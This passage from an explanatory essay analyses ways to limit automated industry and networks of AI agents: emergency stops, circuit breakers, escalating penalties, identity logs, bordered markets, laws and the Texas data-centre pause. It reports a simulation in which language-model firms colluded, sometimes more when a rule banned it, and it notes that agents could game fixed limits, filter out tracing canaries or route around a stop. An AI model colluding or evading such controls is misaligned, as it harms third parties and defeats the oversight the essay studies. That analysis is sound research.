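where *v* is the truck's speed, *t* the delay before it brakes and *a* its deceleration. At 40 kilometres an hour, with a one-second delay and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a truck stops in 42 metres. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, it needs 73 metres. A 50-metre buffer would be safe on the first road and useless on the second. The system can also fail if a vehicle's GPS is wrong or a stop signal doesn't arrive, which is why trucks need their own obstacle sensors and should stop when they lose contact.

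ISO 13850, the general standard for emergency stops, requires a machine to stay stopped until somebody resets the control, and the reset alone must not restart it. Software needs a similar rule, but stopping an agent is harder because it may already have passed work to others. If someone halts a mine's trucks, its planning agent might order the missing ore from another mine. Tomašev and colleagues say that a stopping system must keep track of every task an agent has started or delegated, and include a safe way to resume if the stop proves unnecessary.

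### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker monitors a whole market or network and automatically halts activity when a measured quantity passes a set limit. An emergency stop, by contrast, usually depends on someone noticing the danger or on a sensor in one machine.

American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. At 20 percent they close for the day. The 7 percent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, but nobody can know how prices would have moved without them.

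China had a worse experience. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5 percent fall and an early close after a 7 percent fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. The two limits were so close together that traders who wanted to sell after the first halt had to hurry before the second limit closed the market. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing use a mathematical model to show that the prospect of a halt can make prices more volatile and increase the chance of reaching the limit, which economists call the magnet effect.

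For networks of agents, Tomašev and colleagues suggest measuring how fast transactions multiply, whether one group of agents is taking over a resource, and how quickly agents create new tools. The first response could be to charge more for each transaction or slow down particular agents. The last resort would be to pause all nonessential activity until someone found the cause. Nobody has tested these measures on an industrial network.

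In the truck example, the breaker should stop new orders but leave furnaces and water pumps running. The operator would have to decide beforehand which activities were essential, since a sudden halt could damage a smelter. The magnet effect could occur here too. If agents knew that a battery maker would stop taking orders once its queue reached four weeks, they might all order early as the queue approached that length.

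### Penalties that escalate

A circuit breaker also halts agents that have done nothing wrong. Pierucci and colleagues instead propose public rules that give each agent a standing, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. The rules specify what evidence lowers an agent's standing and how the agent can regain it. One program compares public data with fixed limits, and another applies the penalty and records it. Neither program requires information about what happens inside the agents.

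A system with only two standings, active and suspended, is easy to understand but punishes a small pricing anomaly as harshly as a cartel. More standings allow milder penalties but give designers more limits to set. Pierucci and colleagues argue that checking such rules is still much easier than checking how agents behave together. The rules need checking only once, however many agents join, whereas twenty agents already form 190 pairs to check. This holds only if the public data show the harm, and price data won't show that a river is running dry.

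Pierucci and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulated market. Two companies run by language models repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce. They could avoid competing by taking one good each. The test covered six combinations of models, with 90 runs under each set of rules.

| Rules | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban only | 44.4% | 68.9% |
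| Monitoring and escalating penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and two copies of GPT-5 mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Under the penalty system, fines rose from 35 to 75 and then 100 percent of a round's profit. The system issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so reading the rules was not enough to make the agents obey.

The drop in collusion is large, but the test probably overstates how well the system works. It measured collusion by how far each company specialised and how far one company dominated each good, and the monitoring program used the same two signs to decide whom to penalise. Agents that limited competition in another way could have avoided the fines without being counted as colluding. Profits did fall by 16 percent, but the fines themselves may account for some of that. The agents also received notices explaining how to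 recover their standing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed limits and that a market with two companies and no contracts is much simpler than a real one.

They want the rules to be public so that agents can see what they gain by complying and outsiders can audit the penalties. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of monitoring from agents, who could use them to avoid detection. An operator could address both concerns by publishing the rules and penalties but keeping the timing of inspections secret, as tax authorities do with audits.

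### Names and records

An operator can't fine or suspend an agent without knowing which agent it is and who owns it. Chan and colleagues propose linking each agent to a person or company and giving every running copy its own identifier. If an agent splits a job among helpers, their identifiers can lead back to it. A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private until an authorised person needed it. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents trade only after somebody had verified the owner's legal identity.

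They would also record every transaction in a log where agents can add entries but can't change old ones. Each entry contains a code calculated from the one before, so if someone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match. This doesn't ensure that entries are accurate when they are recorded. If a mine's software reports 500 tonnes of ore when the trucks carried 5,000, the log will preserve the false figure, and someone would have to weigh the ore to discover the error.

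Certificates can fail in a similar way. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without it. Attackers can also steal an agent's identifier or use it to choose a target.

Some agents will have no registered owner. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing them with canaries, which are distinctive pieces of content that reach the agent during an interaction. The company that supplies the AI model then searches its records for the canary to find the account behind the agent. In tests, simply worded canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to interfere. To counter hostile users, the researchers designed canaries that survive paraphrasing, and agents that filter these out do worse at their own tasks. An agent running on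 its owner's computers would escape this search, because no outside supplier would have its records.

### Markets with a border

*Virtual Agent Economies* describes a more ambitious limit, in which agents trade in a market separate from the ordinary economy. They might use their own currency, and an exchange office would control how much they could convert into dollars. If the office converted at most $1 million a day, panicked owners would need 30 days to withdraw $30 million, which would give people time to find out what had gone wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest a simpler barrier, a separate connection for agents that a supplier can close while still taking orders from human customers.

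A completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to buy and sell things that people want. *Virtual Agent Economies* also points out that no single company controls how open the border is. If some truck makers let their agents buy batteries with ordinary money elsewhere, the others may have to follow. The border matters less as more of the economy moves inside it. If most batteries were sold inside the market, closing the border would stop most truck production.

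A separate currency wouldn't contain physical effects, because an agent that bought a mining slot with play money would still dig up real ground. Separation suits planning and bidding better than digging, provided that people check the winning plan before any machine carries it out. The paper recommends starting with small trials, such as sharing water among farms in one district or running a city's delivery vehicles.

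### Gaps between the owners

The companies in the truck example could adopt nearly all these limits and still leave openings between them.

| Where | Limit | Who can act | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Separate zone and emergency stop | Workers and controllers at that mine | An agent orders the missing ore from another mine |
| Purchasing | Weekly and yearly caps | Each company's finance manager | Several companies reach their caps together |
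| Truck factory | Approval of new production lines | The company's board | A supplier builds the line instead |
| Robot maker | Quota of controlled chips | Whoever sets the quota | Stockpiled, smuggled or home-made chips |
| Agents' market | Circuit breaker | The market's operator | Trade moves to a market without one |

Suppose the four mining companies in the earlier battery queue together order 100 truck batteries in a normal week, and each has capped its orders at 20 percent above normal. When the fire slows deliveries, all four order up to their caps, for a total of 120 a week. The battery maker can produce only 105, so the queue grows by 15 a week. After 28 weeks it contains 420 batteries, or four weeks of production. Each finance manager still sees an order within the cap, and each company's records are complete and accurate.

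The battery maker is the only company that sees the total. It could stop accepting orders at that point, except for trucks already under construction. But the company expects future income from a long queue, so it has little reason to turn buyers away, and any buyers it turned away could go to a rival, much as traders moved to other exchanges during the flash crash. A breaker would work better if all the battery makers combined their order figures and stopped accepting orders at the same level. But they could also use those figures to keep prices high, so someone independent would have to hold the data and operate the breaker.

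## Which laws and institutions could hold it to those limits?

A regulator could hold the battery makers' order figures and run the circuit breaker, but most laws that apply to automated industry today each cover a single product, site or company. The main exceptions cover resources that companies share, such as a power grid or a river, because somebody has to add up what everyone takes. Officials could use those laws to limit growth, provided that neighbouring states don't accept the factories they turn away.

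### From the laboratory to the road

The European Union has some of the most detailed rules on AI, but they mostly don't apply to the first step in the truck example. The EU's AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research and development, and this exemption probably covers the software that chooses experiments in the battery laboratory. The laboratory still has to follow ordinary rules on chemicals and workplace safety.

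The act's strictest duties, such as keeping records and arranging human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring workers, or because it is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a lift. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for safety parts.

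Much of a production network's software would belong to neither group. Under the amendment, a system has no safety function if its maker intends it solely for purposes such as automation or better performance. A purchasing agent fits that description, and so does mine-planning software unless a malfunction would endanger people.

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), haul trucks and factory robots now fall mainly under a different law, the Machinery Regulation, most of which applies from 20 January 2027. CEMA, which represents farm machinery makers, says an autonomous mobile machine must stay within a defined working area and alert a supervisor, who can stop it. An outside body must assess any safety part that uses machine learning and can change its own behaviour, according to the certification company Nemko.

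The European Commission must add further AI requirements for machinery by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the wait. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the software was at fault. The wait does leave a gap in the rules on data and records, but manufacturers must still meet the machinery regulation's other safety requirements.

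Technical standards have taken even longer. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. The standards bodies missed two deadlines and published the first standard in October 2026. An industry growing at Binder's headline rate of 0.59 a year would have become 7.5 times as large in that time.

These rules also apply to designs and don't limit how many units can be made. If a company sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new duties start, the amendment lets it keep selling identical units without meeting those duties. A network that copied its machines could make thousands under the old rules, but it would lose the exemption once it significantly changed the design.

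The EU's AI Office has a wider view because it supervises some systems built on general-purpose models, and many companies may use the same model. It can now inspect companies, demand information and impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover while a violation continues, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The inspections and information could help it find a fault that many copies share.

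American state laws focus on the developers of the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Developers must also disclose how much they use outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require an audit. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A shortage that built up over months as many companies placed orders would be hard to fit into that definition. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

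In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six technology companies agreed with President Trump to set up internal controls, a board committee and an external audit, the Associated Press reported. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Mines and driverless vehicles need permits, so regulators can stop a company more directly by suspending or refusing them. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, which took its whole driverless fleet off the state's roads.

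A mining permit can protect a plan that officials would no longer approve. In 2013, Western Australia allowed Rio Tinto to destroy two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge. An excavation the following year revealed how important the site was, but the law had no procedure for reopening the decision, and the company blasted the shelters in 2020. A fast-growing network would accumulate many outdated permits unless they expired or officials could revise them.

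| Law or agreement | What it covers | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | One AI system or model | Its provider, and in some cases the company using it |
| EU Machinery Regulation | One type of machine and its safety parts | Mainly the manufacturer |
| California's AI law | One developer's most powerful models | The developer |
| White House accord | Each company that signed | Nobody in court |
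| Mining permit | One site | The permit holder |
| Driverless vehicle permit | One company's fleet | The permit holder |
| Competition law | Agreements between companies | The companies that agreed |

Competition law is the only law in the table that deals mainly with relations between companies, but it may not apply to pricing programs that learn to keep prices high without any agreement.

### Who pays when nothing is broken?

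The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective products. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that an injured person has to show that a defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses.

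Courts must also consider how a product continues to learn and the risks of connecting it to other products, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). A truck that drives safely alone but misreads signals from another maker's trucks could therefore be defective. If both makers are liable for a crash, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and the makers then divide the cost between themselves.

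The directive wouldn't help the bus companies in the battery example, which couldn't buy batteries after four mining companies had filled the queue. Only individuals can claim under it, and the purchasing agents weren't defective. The EU had proposed a separate AI liability law that would have helped people sue companies for negligence. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew it in 2025, so negligence claims still depend on each country's law.

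The new directive also has to become national law before people can rely on it fully. By June 2026, only Hungary had adopted its version, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Britain is considering similar rules and expects a final report from its Law Commission in late 2027.

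Harm that several companies cause together raises an older problem. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant, and by that test it can turn out that none of the companies caused it. Suppose four refineries each take 15 percent of a river's flow, and the town's wells run dry if the total exceeds 40 percent. Together the refineries take 60 percent, but any three of them would still take 45 percent, so each owner can truthfully tell a court that the wells would have run dry even without its refinery.

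In an article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. Machines that learn add to the problem. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The Responsibility Gap* that people can't fairly blame a manufacturer for behaviour it could neither predict nor control.

Courts have sometimes got around the first problem. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a drug had harmed the daughters of women who took it, but the daughters couldn't tell which company had made their mothers' pills. California's supreme court let them claim damages from the main makers in proportion to market share. The same principle would make each refinery on the river pay a quarter of the damages.

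This works if someone can identify the companies and measure their shares, which the logs and identifiers proposed for AI agents would make possible. But compensation comes after the wells have failed. An authority that grants all the water permits could prevent the damage by capping the total at 40 percent. Australia has limited total extraction from its largest river system in roughly this way since the 1990s.

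### Texas stops connecting data centres

Electricity is a similar point of control, and Texas tried using it in 2026. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit new data centres before connecting them. Developers had to state how much power and water each project would use, who was paying for it and who controlled it. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Data centres accounted for about 90 percent of the requests.

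The same day, ERCOT stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on, as National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports. It also postponed Batch Zero, a study to work out how much power each of a large group of projects could have. The study also covered other large users, so a big automated factory might have had to wait, although a small one could still have connected.

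Some data centres had ways around the pause. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) lists projects in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region and projects that generate all their own power on site as likely exceptions. A day after the order, lawyers suggested in Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) that developers in a hurry consider starting without an ERCOT connection. Critics complained that Abbott's measures missed most of the mid-size projects proposed in the state, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026).

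On 21 September, Abbott closed part of this gap by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres as well. That second pause ended in mid-November. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre. The agency said ERCOT had completed its audit, but National Law Review reports that ERCOT was still working on it, with findings due on 10 December. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended.

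By then Abbott had lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a stricter halt. She takes office on 19 January 2027 and plans to block approvals until the legislature passes rules on power, water, tax breaks and how much say residents get in projects, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026). She can probably extend the pause alone, but new laws need votes from a Republican state senate. Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports that she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval. A bill that most senators support would set rules on cooling, water reporting, the grid and tax breaks, but not until September 2027.

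The Texas case shows that a grid operator can hold back very large projects within a day. But the operator has the most power before a site connects. A company with an existing connection could replace its workers with robots, or get more output from the same electricity, without making a new request. The officials were also trying to protect water supplies and household bills. If an automated factory used little water and paid for its own power lines, they might have no legal reason to refuse it, however fast its owner was expanding.

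Two lesser-known measures may be more useful than the pause. O'Donovan's *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* describes a 2025 Texas law that lets the grid operator, ERCOT, cut power to data centres in an emergency. The utility regulator's staff have also proposed a standard contract for all large users, including industrial plants. It would require data on water and energy use, let officials audit the site and allow ERCOT to reassign a customer's grid capacity in certain circumstances. With those powers, officials could keep checking a factory after it opened.

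### The neighbour who says yes

Binder expects that regulation will slow automated industry but probably can't stop it. If one American state bans the robots, he argues, the factories will move to a neighboring state that allows them, and that state will collect the profits. If the United States holds back and China doesn't, China will soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from obtaining the robots and AI systems, and any country that obtained them anyway would be vastly richer within a few years.

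In his earlier example of two equal economies, the one that reinvests everything grows at 0.8 a year and the one that reinvests half grows at 0.4. After *t* years, the first is larger by a factor of

e^(0.8*t*) / e^(0.4*t*) = e^(0.4*t*).

| Years | Reinvests everything | Reinvests half | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 54.6 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

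If the faster economy switched to reinvesting half after two years, its people would have gone without for only those two years, and from then on could consume more than twice as much as their neighbours. It could also build more than twice as many weapons, which would probably worry the neighbours more.

A temporary pause sets an economy back less than permanently slower growth does. If one economy stops growing for six months while another keeps growing at a continuous rate of 0.8 per year, the first falls behind by a factor of 1.5, but the ratio stays constant once both grow at the same rate again. If doubling takes three years, as in the more cautious version of Binder's estimate, the same pause puts the other economy only 12 percent ahead. A government might accept that for a safety inspection, even if it would never accept a permanently lower growth rate.

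Texas also complicates the argument about neighbouring states, because a permissive state may not stay permissive. Abbott had courted technology companies for a decade and in November 2025 called Texas the epicentre of AI, but less than a year later he ordered the pause. Residents have reason to object, because they bear the noise and compete for water while much of the profit can go to investors elsewhere. In a Gallup poll in May, seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their own communities. But Binder needs only one permissive place, and companies are already looking for alternatives. After the election Elon Musk, who had supported Abbott, said that data centres in space looked attractive.

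### Agreeing on a pace

If both economies in Binder's example agreed to reinvest half, neither would fall behind, and each would consume the other half. They face the same choice as the two manganese refineries in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, except that no court can fine a country that breaks its promise.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three initial steps in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, the news agency ANI reported. The proposal concerns the development of AI models. Slowing that development would delay software capable of running a whole industry. But once such software existed, factories could copy themselves without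 better models, so limiting physical growth would take a separate agreement.

Such an agreement may not need every country to sign. Only a few countries can make advanced chips, and they could refuse to supply anyone who broke the limit. That would work until others learned to make the chips or managed without them.

It also depends on how soon inspectors would notice cheating. Suppose the limit is 0.4 a year and one country secretly grows at 0.8. If inspectors can measure industrial output to within a fraction *ε*, they will notice the excess after about

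ln(1 + *ε*) / 0.4 years.

That is about three months with a 10 percent error and eight months with a 30 percent error, by which point the cheat is already 30 percent ahead.

Power use is probably the easiest thing to measure. Grid operators meter it, and satellites can see solar farms and the heat from large power stations. Planned demand is a much worse guide, because developers request power for projects they may never build. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, excluded 373 projects totalling 302 gigawatts from its first study and put only 66 gigawatts in the top tier. Metering also shows little about what the power is used for, since a data centre may be training a new model or streaming films.

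Inspectors can count chips and robots as they leave the factory. The 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, let each country station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. For 13 years, they checked what left the plants. But inspectors at one factory can't see what a second one makes, and the treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied.

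Satellites can usually spot a new factory under construction, but they can't see the machines inside once the roof is finished. Inspectors would therefore compare several measurements. If a plant's operator reported making 10,000 robots but received 40,000 robot controllers, the operator would have to explain the difference.

A secret network could try to avoid all of this by starting small. Suppose it begins at 1 percent of the size of the open economy and grows at 0.8 a year. If the open economy grows at the agreed 0.4, the secret network takes 5.8 years to reach a tenth of the open economy's size. If the agreement bans growth altogether, it takes 2.9 years. A moderate limit therefore gives inspectors twice as long to find the network as a complete ban does. Inspectors would also have a good chance of tracing its purchases, because a small network would need chips, bearings and other parts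 from outside.

These inspections could detect runaway growth but would probably miss runaway coordination. The four mining companies filled the battery queue without building a factory or using any more power. To detect this, an inspector would have had to read several companies' order books, which companies guard more closely than their electricity data.
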